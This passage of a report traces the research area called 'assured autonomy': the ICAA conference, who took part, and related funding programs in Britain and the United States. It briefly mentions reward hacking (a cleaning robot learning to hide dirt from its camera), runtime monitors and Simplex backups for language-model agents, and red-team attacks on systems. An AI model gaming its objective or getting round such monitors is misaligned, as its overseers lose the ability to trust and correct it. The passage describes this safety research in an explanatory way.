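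The contents pages in IEEE (2022), IEEE (2023) and IEEE's *2024 International Conference on Assured Autonomy* (2024) give the authors' employers, which makes it possible to count who took part:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | March 22–24 | June 6–8 | October 10–11 |
| Place | Online | Laurel, Maryland | Nashville, Tennessee |
| Papers | 16 | 22 | 9 full papers, 9 works in progress |
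| Papers with a Johns Hopkins or Vanderbilt author | 12 (75%) | 8 (36%) | 8 (44%) |

The computer science bibliography dblp lists the location of the first conference, ICAA 2022, as both "Virtual Event" and Fajardo, Puerto Rico, so the organizers may have hoped to meet in person.

Johns Hopkins backed all three editions. For 2023, CPS-VO's *ICAA 2023* lists APL as a supporter and says the organizers had applied for support from IEEE's Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society. For 2024, Vanderbilt ISIS's *Call for Papers ICAA'24* lists the Johns Hopkins institute as the sponsor and the IEEE society as "technical co-sponsor," which normally means helping with the technical program but not providing money. The organizers dropped "IEEE" from the conference's title that year, though IEEE still published the papers.

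None of these announcements lists DARPA as a sponsor, and the second and third conferences took place after DARPA's program was due to end. The conference therefore didn't depend on DARPA's contracts, though it relied heavily on Johns Hopkins.

DARPA people still attended ICAA. William Martin, who had succeeded Neema as program leader, gave a keynote in 2023 on research involving both assurance and AI, according to ICAA's *Keynotes*. Signe Redfield spoke about a guide to best practices that an IEEE working group was compiling. She had earlier described 26 unsolved problems in verifying autonomous systems at the CCC's first workshop.

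Neema, who created DARPA's program, published under the name after leaving the agency. Neema left in September 2022, according to SoS-VO's *HCSS 2025 Program Committee*, and co-wrote a paper for the 2023 conference after moving to Vanderbilt. The paper was about using formal methods to stop large language models from making things up, a subject far from vehicle navigation.

### Who took part

Johns Hopkins and Vanderbilt also supplied most of the organizers, including all six listed in 2023. Gabor Karsai of Vanderbilt chaired the conference that year, and it met in APL's home town. In 2024 the chair came from APL and Vanderbilt hosted. ICAA's call for papers that year listed nine organizing posts, three of them held by people from the software company MathWorks, the company Subgradient, and Ulster University.

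Johns Hopkins and Vanderbilt's share of the papers fell sharply after the first year, a good sign for a conference that began as one university's internal meeting. In 2024, when the conference met in Nashville, their share was 44%, but outsiders contributed more early results than full papers. Six of the nine full papers had a Johns Hopkins or Vanderbilt author, compared with only two of the nine works in progress, which were limited to four pages.

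Besides the two universities, only the U.S. Army had authors at all three editions. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the research institute SRI, the University of Florida and the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth each had authors at two. This suggests that a small group of institutions other than the hosts took part regularly.

The Air Force center's researchers are largely missing from the conference. Warren Dixon, Matthew Hale, Miroslav Pajic, Ufuk Topcu and Michael Zavlanos all worked at the center, which had "assured autonomy" in its title, but none wrote a paper for any of the three editions. If the conference were the natural meeting place for a field, at least one of them would probably have published there.

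### What the papers are about

The next table sorts all 56 papers by title. The first three rows match DARPA's three main ideas. Some titles could fit more than one row, so the totals are approximate.

| Subject | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a system before use | 3 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Monitoring it or switching to a backup | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Updating the argument for its safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
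| Assurance in general | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Other work on vehicles, robots and physical systems | 4 | 6 | 8 | 18 |
| AI, data or computer security, with no physical machine in the title | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |

About a third of the papers deal with one of DARPA's three ideas. Some closely resemble Neema's plans. In 2023, for example, two researchers from the company Weather Gage Technologies presented a "watchdog" that checks whether an unmanned ship with AI on board is obeying the rules for avoiding collisions at sea, the same rules Neema's imaginary ship had to obey. A team mostly from APL presented a backup controller for avoiding collisions.

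"Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems," from Vanderbilt, is the only paper on updating the safety argument. Vanderbilt's Institute for Software Integrated Systems (ISIS) lists it among the publications of its DARPA project. No title in any year contains the words "assurance case."

Papers at the other extreme don't concern machines that act in the physical world. They cover disguising emails to get past spam filters, bias in chatbots, the ethics of data breaches, a conversational assistant for doctors, and using a language model to translate software from C++ to Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors.

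The organizers had invited this breadth. In their 2023 call, they asked for ways to detect, respond to and recover from violations of AI safety, security and privacy, a description that fits computer security at least as well as vehicle safety. The 2024 call was closer to DARPA's program, with topics such as runtime assurance, formally verified AI and systems that learn in the field, though it also added foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Yet only four of the 18 papers that year dealt with DARPA's ideas, compared with nine of 22 the year before. These numbers are too small to show a trend.

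Only one of the 56 titles, "Architecting Systems for Assured Autonomy," from Northrop Grumman, contains the exact phrase. Authors don't have to repeat a conference's name, but many titles at a robotics conference would include the word "robot" because that is what researchers there call the thing they study.

### No later edition found

No announcement of a 2025 or 2026 edition has turned up. The events list on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal ends with Nashville, but this is weak evidence that no later edition was held, because the site seems unmaintained. Its *CALL FOR PAPERS* page still opens with the 2024 call, and most of the text below that is placeholder Latin.

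The conference never met on a regular schedule. The second edition came about 14 months after the first, and the third 16 months after the second. By December 2026, 26 months had passed since the third. The organizers may have ended the series, paused it or announced a new edition somewhere obscure. By comparison, a workshop on formal methods for autonomous systems met every year from 2019 to 2026, according to *Eighth International Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2026).

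### A survey of the subject

*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023), a paper from the first conference, sorts recent assurance methods by the stage of a machine's life at which engineers would use them. It uses the V-model, a standard diagram of an engineering project. The left side of the V runs down from requirements to detailed design, and the right side runs up from testing the parts to operating the whole machine.

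| Stage | Methods |
|---|---|
| Development | AI safety, learning from human feedback, estimating uncertainty, giving costly mistakes more weight in training, formal methods |
| Acquisition | Standards, software testing, automatic generation of tests, performance metrics |
| Sustainment | Runtime monitoring, resilience to faults |

The survey was for government officials who buy machines, and who have to plan tests and explain the remaining risk to their superiors. Ellis and colleagues used a simple calculation to show them why exhaustive testing is hopeless. A color camera image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, and each can take 16,777,216 values, so there are 16,777,216^65,536 possible images, a number with more than 470,000 digits.

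They also described how researchers had tried to improve on code coverage, which a single photograph can satisfy when the software is a neural network. The researchers proposed "neuron coverage", the percentage of a network's neurons that the tests activate. If a network has 1,000 neurons and the test pictures activate 900, coverage is 90%. This is harder to satisfy with one picture, but later studies found it insufficient for testing. A neuron can be active while the network gives a wrong answer, so activating it once reveals little about whether it works correctly.

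Ellis and colleagues concluded from the number of references in each part of the survey that most research had gone into development, and that the other two stages needed more. The catalog of DARPA's tools has a similar imbalance. In the survey, evidence from every stage ends up in an assurance case, but assurance cases have no category of their own.

Ellis and colleagues credited DARPA's program with advances in formal methods and runtime monitoring. They warned that the remaining gaps would stay unclear unless the community made a coordinated effort to fit such methods into ordinary engineering. They wrote about "learning enabled autonomous systems" (LEAS) and did not call the subject "assured autonomy." They described their survey as a preliminary attempt, with a case study still to come. The survey is a useful overview for a buyer, but it doesn't define a field or its limits.

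### Where DARPA's researchers published

The researchers DARPA funded already had their own conferences. The main papers on NNV, Vanderbilt's tool for verifying neural networks, appeared at the Formal Methods conference in 2019 and at Computer Aided Verification in 2020 and 2023, according to NNV's *Publications*. None of the three titles contains "assured autonomy."

In slides for a talk, Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt, who worked on all three papers, described coming from the research community around Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control, a conference on machines that combine continuous motion with software that switches between modes. The slides list Assured Autonomy as a sponsor, alongside the Air Force, the Navy, Toyota and others. Johnson also co-wrote two papers for the 2022 ICAA and attended the 2024 edition, according to Vanderbilt ISIS's *ICAA 2024 hosted by VU-ISIS*. So Johnson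 was willing to publish under the name, but described the hybrid systems community as home and Assured Autonomy as a source of funding.

The program's other papers don't have "assured autonomy" in their titles either. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal lists "Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks" and "Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers," both from 2020, and the paper that introduced VerifAI, the Berkeley toolkit. The phrase is also missing from the titles of the Vanderbilt papers on detecting rain and estimating collision risk, and of the study of Boeing's taxiing aircraft by Asaadi, Denney and Pai.

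These papers are only a selection, and a good title describes a result rather than the program that paid for it. Still, several of the titles contain "learning-enabled," part of DARPA's name for the components it wanted to assure. Researchers seem to have found that term more useful in a title than the program's name.

### The phrase in other places

A few researchers with no obvious reason to please DARPA or Johns Hopkins have adopted "assured autonomy". In 2024, four researchers from universities in Denmark and Sweden organized a conference session in Crete, which they described in *Verification and Learning for Assured Autonomy* (Pardo Jimenez, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2025). They wanted specialists in formal methods, control and AI to discuss how to give guarantees for cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components. Their use of the name is very close to DARPA's. The session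 is the best evidence that the name reached European researchers, though it was one session within a larger conference.

A CPS-Week workshop in Saint-Malo, France, in May 2026 used a variant of the name. The title on its website is *Interactive Co-Design of Safe and Assured Autonomous Systems*, and its topics on EasyChair, a conference submission service, include "assured autonomy". The organizers, from UC Berkeley and UC Irvine, wanted to turn the unwritten knowledge of operators and regulators into specifications that engineers can check.

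At least one outside publication has also used the CCC's much broader definition. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025), a workshop report, quotes its wording about understanding and mitigating the risks of autonomous systems in society. The participants then focused mainly on safety, which suggests that the full definition was broader than they needed.

A recent use comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources. *Assured Autonomy: How Operations Research Powers and Orchestrates Generative AI Systems* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) covers AI agents that place orders, route vehicles or allocate hospital resources. A journal accepted the paper in May 2026.

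Such an agent might order stock for a warehouse whose trucks can carry 100 pallets a day. An engineer can state the limit in the language model's instructions, but the model may still propose 120 pallets, because instructions influence its output but don't guarantee it. Dai and colleagues therefore want the limit built into the system that generates the plan. They would also search for the worst conditions the plan might face, such as a surge in demand during a breakdown. Finally, they would monitor the agent in use, with rules fixed in advance for when it must hand over to a person or a more cautious policy.

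Some of this resembles DARPA's program, including the concern with distribution shift and the use of monitors and backups. But the paper cites neither a document about that program nor the CCC's report. Dai works at Johns Hopkins, so the phrase may have come from there. Or the four researchers may have joined two ordinary words, as NASA perhaps did before them. Either way, the name is now used for software agents that need not have any connection to a vehicle.

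### Why counting the phrase would mislead

No database page has turned up that counts the papers using "assured autonomy" each year, or that compares the phrase with "runtime assurance" or "explainable AI." Such counts would help show how far the name has spread, but they would need careful interpretation.

A full-text search would find every paper that acknowledges funding from the Assured Autonomy program. The count would probably rise soon after 2018 and fall a few years after the contracts ended, even if nobody had adopted the name for their own work. The search would also find any paper that cites an ICAA paper, because the reference includes the conference's name. A title search avoids both problems but would find only one of ICAA's own 56 papers.

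Counts of papers that use the phrase can also mislead, since researchers publish more every year. If those papers rose from 20 to 30 while all papers on the safety of autonomous systems rose from 1,000 to 2,000, the name would look more popular even though its share had fallen from 2% to 1.5%.

The biggest problem with searching for the name is that it would miss related work. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveys conditional evidence, the idea that connected the parts of Neema's program. The researchers extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance from 2014 to 2024. The abstract mentions "assured CPS" (cyber-physical systems) but not "assured autonomy."

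Ivan Ruchkin co-wrote a paper for the 2023 ICAA and works at the University of Florida, which leads the Air Force center. In October 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng and Ruchkin, 2026) set out a research agenda that joins testing, verification and evidence from operation across a system's whole life. Its eight keywords included "runtime assurance" and "trustworthy AI" but not "assured autonomy."

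## What other names has the same research gone by?

Sponsors in Britain and the United States have funded closely related research under at least four other names since 2017. Of these sponsors, only DARPA cited Assured Autonomy as a forerunner, in its call for a later program. Some of DARPA's technical terms, especially "learning-enabled," spread more widely than the program's name.

The last two columns of this table refer to each program's call for proposals or launch documents:

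| Program | Main sponsor | Dates | Money | Cites DARPA's 2017 program | Uses "learning-enabled" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assuring Autonomy International Programme | Lloyd's Register Foundation | 2018–2023 | £12 million | No | No |
| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems | UK Research and Innovation | From 2020 | £33.7 million | No | No |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | National Science Foundation | Deadlines in 2023 and 2024 | $20 million | No | Yes |
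| Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning | DARPA | 2023 to early 2027, as planned | No total found | Yes | No |

### York: "assuring autonomy"

On November 9, 2017, less than three months after DARPA's announcement, the University of York (2017) announced the similarly named Assuring Autonomy International Programme. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that supports safety engineering, pledged £10 million, and the university added £2 million. John McDermid, a specialist in software safety, would lead the program for five years.

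The dates suggest that York's idea was independent of DARPA's, despite the similar names. York traced its program to the foundation's review of robotics and autonomous systems, published in October 2016, ten months before DARPA's program opened. The review identified assurance and regulation as one of the biggest obstacles to using such machines. A £12 million agreement also usually takes more than three months to arrange. The partners could still have chosen the title late, with DARPA's in mind, but no evidence of this has turned up.

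York's program covered all three of DARPA's main ideas. Kelly (2018), in *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, listed verification and monitoring among the "critical barriers" to assurance. Because traditional safety processes could not deal with machines that learn in operation, Kelly also planned research on "dynamic assurance," the term Neema had used for his third technical area. The planned research included "dynamic safety cases" (a safety case is an assurance case about safety). A related European training network offered a research post on moving safety cases "from Design Time to Run Time."

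The shared term is the best sign that York knew of DARPA's plans, but it is weak evidence. York had 30 years of experience in safety research, and its specialists could easily have realized on their own that a fixed safety case doesn't suit a changing machine. A personal link came later, when Radu Calinescu, a member of Kelly's team, co-wrote the 2023 study that built a table of errors for TaxiNet, the network from Boeing's taxiing aircraft. That connects York with DARPA's test problem but doesn't show where the British program came from.

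York worked "bottom up" from particular uses, whereas DARPA's teams built general tools and tried them on a few vehicles. York's first five demonstration projects included construction machinery with Volvo in Sweden, a medication system in an intensive care unit in Derby, and road vehicles in Japan. By the end of 2023 the program had funded 26 such projects, published 169 papers and trained more than 1,000 people, according to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*.

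A successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, opened in April 2024 with the same two partners. It was still posting news in October 2026, so York has used the name for nine years, much longer than DARPA's program lasted. But the centre describes its £10 million partnership as research on "AI and safety," and York chose another name for its doctoral training, which Lloyd's Register Foundation announced in *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts*. The money came from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder, which was supporting 16 universities to train AI researchers. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, has since agreed to support two of York's doctoral students as part of a project on maritime autonomy, according to its announcement, *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy*.

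### Britain: "trustworthy autonomous systems"

In June 2020, UKRI committed £33 million to a program called Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, with a coordinating hub at Southampton. The University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) defines autonomous systems to include automated software and "smart" devices as well as cars, drones and robots, which is broader than DARPA's emphasis on vehicles.

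According to Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, whether a system was "trustworthy" would depend on both objective assurance and certification and the more subjective views of users, industry and the public. Horizon gave genetically modified crops and fracking as warnings of how public opinion can affect a technology. An autonomous bus with an excellent assurance case would not be trustworthy in this sense if passengers refused to board it.

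The CCC's workshops gave "assured autonomy" a similar meaning in the same year. UKRI divided the research among "nodes" for verification, resilience, functionality, security, trust, and governance and regulation. UKRI (2021) later offered £3 million for research on ways to trace who is responsible for a machine's decisions and failures, and invited lawyers, philosophers and sociologists to apply alongside engineers. DARPA's tools might show that a car's camera network had met unfamiliar fog before a crash, but they could not settle whether the manufacturer or the owner should pay.

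UKRI's verification node overlapped with DARPA's work on proof before use, and research on resilience can include monitoring and recovery, but UKRI did not list updating an assurance case among the subjects. UKRI traced the program to the "Big Ideas" initiative of one of its research councils, and it mentions neither DARPA nor learning-enabled components in its account of the background. This suggests that the program was a response to the same machines but arose independently of DARPA's. York's researchers took part in both British efforts, and Calinescu led the resilience node (UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched*).

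UKRI also enforced the name. Applicants to the 2021 call could submit any title, but UKRI would change the titles of successful projects to include the program's name. Grant holders had to refer to the program and use its branding on posters, press releases and publications. The number of British projects called "trustworthy autonomous systems" therefore partly reflects these rules.

The name was used for a meeting, the First International Symposium on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, held in Edinburgh in July 2023 (*Proceedings of the First International Symposium on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2023)). But the hub's director, Gopal Ramchurn, went on to head another UKRI-backed organization, Responsible AI UK (Responsible AI UK's *RAi Annual Report 2023-24* (2024)). Responsible AI UK and a European partner applied lessons from the earlier program to AI in general in *Advancing Trustworthy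 Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### The National Science Foundation: "safe learning-enabled systems"

In February 2023, the National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a $20 million program with DARPA's adjective "learning-enabled" in its name. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) required every applicant to describe the system's "learning-enabled components" and explain why they were suitable.

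Applicants also had to state the assumptions about the environment under which their safety claims would hold. For example, a team might promise that its warehouse robot would never come within a meter of a person, provided that the floor was dry and the lights were on. This is essentially conditional evidence, though NSF did not use the term. NSF also wanted systems to be monitored during use. Michael Littman of NSF asked how to build software that "remains safe even as it continues to adapt," according to Federal News Network. NSF did not ask for assurance cases, but its criterion for the program's success was much like one: developers should be able to explain informally why a system was safe and then back the explanation with rigorous evidence.

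NSF did not mention DARPA in its description of the program. It probably picked up the term "learning-enabled" from researchers, since by 2023 many papers had used it in their titles, including several that DARPA had funded.

Part of the motivation for NSF's program came from concern about advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, recommended $5 million for the program as part of its work on those risks. It could observe NSF's review of proposals, but NSF chose the winners. NSF's list of dangers included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives," a standard concern in research on advanced AI. For example, a cleaning robot might learn to hide dirt from its own camera. DARPA had worried more about networks that misread a scene. NSF also accepted work on medicine, finance and criminal justice, but ruled out research on defending systems against attackers.

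NSF announced the first 11 projects, worth $10.9 million. Researchers in Illinois and South Carolina would build a "Data-enabled Simplex," named after Sha's backup architecture. A team from the University of Pennsylvania and UC Berkeley, which had both taken part in DARPA's program, would connect the design of systems with safety monitoring during their use. Harvard's project was about generative AI such as ChatGPT.

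Two years later, NSF's investigators met other AI researchers in Philadelphia. Most of the investigators had come from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). DARPA had brought together largely the same specialties. The attendees included Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt, who had listed Assured Autonomy as a sponsor, and Corina Păsăreanu, who led the TaxiNet error study and was a discussion leader at the workshop. The guest list also included people from outside NSF's program, so attendance alone doesn't show who received its money.

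The participants could not agree on one definition of safety. They noted that a robot spilling water causes less harm in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance. They also discussed attacks on AI agents, although NSF had excluded attackers from its call. The name had also changed again, with researchers from "Safe Learning-Enabled Systems" discussing the "Science of Safe AI" at a university center for "Trustworthy AI."

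The Computing Community Consortium advertised NSF's webinar for applicants in 2023. The consortium had complained in a 2020 report that there was no national research program on assured autonomy. NSF was now paying for much of the engineering described in that report, under a different title.

### DARPA's successor: "assured neuro symbolic learning and reasoning"

DARPA's 2022 program, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), is the only one of the four documented to have grown out of Assured Autonomy. Neema was ANSR's first manager, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Seeking Proposals for ANSR Program to Improve Trustworthy AI* (2022). In the call for proposals, dated June 1, DARPA described Assured Autonomy as "ongoing," so that program had apparently run past its planned finish in April.

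DARPA credited Assured Autonomy with tools for verification, simulation, monitoring and recovery, and with a framework for assurance cases, but gave two reasons why these were not enough. When engineers found a defect in a learned component, they could do little except retrain it, and retraining might not remove the defect. The backup could also keep a machine safe while ruining its mission. For example, if a drone has a 2% chance of triggering its backup in any minute and flies home whenever this happens, its chance of completing an hour-long mission is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%.

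ANSR was therefore meant to improve the learned component itself. "Neuro-symbolic" AI combines a neural network with explicit knowledge such as rules, equations or maps. For example, a network might rate a moving object in a blurry aerial picture 55% likely to be a boat and 45% likely to be a truck, without using its location. A map shows that the object is on a road, where trucks are, say, 100 times as common as boats. Multiplying the truck's 0.45 by 100 gives 45, compared with 0.55 for the boat, so the object is about 99% likely to be a truck.

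DARPA wanted the combination to involve more than a correction at the end. One approach it sketched would alternate during training between adjusting the network to fit the data and searching for equations or short programs that reproduce the same data. Engineers can verify a short program far more easily than a large network. DARPA cited an earlier experiment in which a system had learned such programs and avoided crashes in unfamiliar surroundings.

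The planned test was more ambitious than keeping an aircraft on a taxiway. A drone would explore a crowded city without help, identify who was friendly or hostile, and choose its own route. It would also carry an "effects payload," a military term that can include weapons, and a human would supervise the payload's use. In 2017 Neema had limited Assured Autonomy to movement, excluding combat decisions.

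DARPA now treated assurance as one part of trustworthiness, defining a trustworthy system as one that is robust, predictable, and supported by an assurance framework that gathers and analyzes evidence. A separate team would attack the other teams' systems and test their safety claims, with a target of less than 5% loss of performance. Using a separate team addresses a weakness of the earlier demonstrations, in which some teams had chosen the faults their own monitors had to catch.

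The program had the same three-phase schedule as Assured Autonomy and would run from January 2023 to early January 2027. Alvaro Velasquez had replaced Neema as manager by September 2023 (DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023)). The only funding figure found, in SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, is $5.4 million for one research institute. In the technical part of the call, DARPA replaced its own term "learning-enabled" with "ML components," for machine learning, months before NSF put "learning-enabled" in a program title.

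### Researchers under several names

Ufuk Topcu has worked under more of these names than most. He joined the Air Force's assured autonomy center in 2018 or 2019 and chaired the CCC's workshops soon afterwards. By April 2026, his university's Oden Institute had published *Ufuk Topcu on the Future of Trustworthy Autonomy* (2026), which describes a new Defense Department project on "dynamic certification" that he leads with partners at five other universities. Topcu wants certification to be a continual process of assessing what engineers know about a system's behavior, under what conditions, and how confidently.

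That is continual assurance under a new title. The report Topcu co-wrote in 2020 had already described the idea, so he didn't need to borrow it in 2026. That report also had "Trust" in its title, so the change of name is smaller than it looks. His research group belongs to the Oden Institute's Center for Autonomy. The plain name is convenient for a center that lists seven sponsors, including NSF, NASA, DARPA, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force.

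A group led from Stanford called its work "safe" autonomy, although its sponsor, NASA, had named a research thrust "assured autonomy" in 2013. The NASA University Leadership Initiative's *Safe Aviation Autonomy* describes methods to verify neural networks, monitor "machine learning-enabled components" for uncertainty, and hand control to trusted software. It includes two of DARPA's three ideas and uses DARPA's abbreviation, LEC. Mykel Kochenderfer, a member of the team, had co-written the Stanford proof about the taxiing aircraft.

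The Air Force Research Laboratory also uses both "assured" and "safe." It helps pay for the University of Florida's assured autonomy center. Kerianne Hobbs, who co-wrote the survey of runtime assurance that opens with the F-16 rescue, has the title "Safe Autonomy Lead" (Zacharias (2024), in *Agility Matters*). Zacharias still calls the method "run time assurance" and recommends it for enforcing limits on autonomous aircraft.

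The University of Maryland uses the name "Development, Test & Evaluation, Verification & Validation" of autonomy, or DTEVV, which it took from the people who test military equipment. Its *New Initiatives Push Toward Safe & Reliable Autonomous Systems* announced a graduate program in DTEVV, with money from the Navy. Once the university approves the program, students will be able to earn a certificate after four courses and a master's degree after ten. The courses would teach some of the skills that assured autonomy requires. The Navy's grant also helped pay for a workshop planned for February 2026.

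### Names in use in 2025 and 2026

Recent calls and meetings still use "assured," but more often with "AI" than with "autonomy." A national security workshop in March 2026 had a session on "Trusted and Assured AI" (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, *7th RAAINS Workshop*, 2026). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence used the phrase "trustworthy, safe, and assured AI" for a symposium that November (AAAI, *The 3rd Symposium on AI Trustworthiness and Risk Assessment for Challenged Contexts*). The British government gave £10.5 million to a new Centre for AI Measurement, part of its AI Assurance Innovation Fund (Horton, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, 2026). The term "AI assurance" can cover software that approves loans as well as software that steers ships.

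Researchers who study agents built on language models have not settled on a name. One workshop in 2026 was called TrustAgenticAI, and ICLR's *Agentic AI in the Wild* advertised "reliable autonomy." *The 1st International Workshop on Composable Resilience for Agentic AI*, held at DSN, a conference on dependable computing, proposed dividing an agent's work into parts that engineers can analyze separately. The CPS-Week workshop on "safe and assured autonomous systems" treated language models as a tool for writing specifications, not as systems to be assured.

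The only clear case found of "assured autonomy" being applied to such agents is the operations research paper by Dai and colleagues. It describes an "autonomy paradox" that DARPA's teams would have recognized, in which an agent needs more formal structure and stricter limits as its users give it more freedom.

These researchers have adopted DARPA's methods more widely than the name "assured autonomy." *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) treats the safety of language-model agents as a problem of runtime assurance, because an agent's actions change the situation it faces next. The paper cites a test of 16 agents in which none scored above 60% for safety overall. The agents averaged 68.4% for the safety of what they wrote but 30.4% for the safety of what they did. The paper concludes that no single layer of protection can be enough.

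*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture as particularly relevant to language-model agents but hard to adapt to them. A car's switch can compare a distance with a limit and then brake. An agent that manages a company's files might misunderstand a request and delete the wrong folder, and there may be no measurement that reveals the mistake in time. The trusted backup is also harder to define, since stopping halfway through a transfer of records could do more damage than finishing it.

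Work on physical machines has kept more of the old vocabulary. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* refers to "learning-enabled controllers" and builds on Simplex. In their research agenda from October 2026, Zheng and Ruchkin use Simplex to apply the results of earlier checks. Testing supplies the thresholds for an alarm, and verification supplies the properties that the monitor enforces. Neema had wanted his teams to pass evidence along in a similar way.

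### Does the work follow the money?

The evidence that funders shaped these names is strongest for titles. UKRI rewrote the titles of the projects it funded, and NSF told applicants to begin theirs with "SLES," the initials of its program. As public money moved from autonomous systems toward AI in general, Ramchurn's organization moved too, and York added "safe AI" to its existing name. A cynic could also say that the Defense Department paid again, under the name "dynamic certification," for an idea Topcu had published six years earlier.

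But that idea was unfinished in 2020, and a sponsor can reasonably pay for more work on it. ANSR also had a different technical plan from Assured Autonomy, though the two programs shared a manager and a schedule. The new plan included a new kind of learning algorithm and a team of attackers, which Neema would not have needed if he had only wanted to relabel the old program.

Much of the variety also arose because safety engineers, test engineers and machine learning specialists all want evidence that a machine will behave well, but each group already had its own word for it. York's name reflects its history in safety engineering and Maryland's reflects military testing, and neither had previously adopted "assured autonomy."

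Technical terms have changed less because they help researchers find and reuse particular results. An engineer who reads "Simplex" expects the same arrangement of parts, whoever funded the research. "Safe," "trustworthy" and "assured" describe the engineer's goal, so a sponsor can replace one with another without any change to the software.
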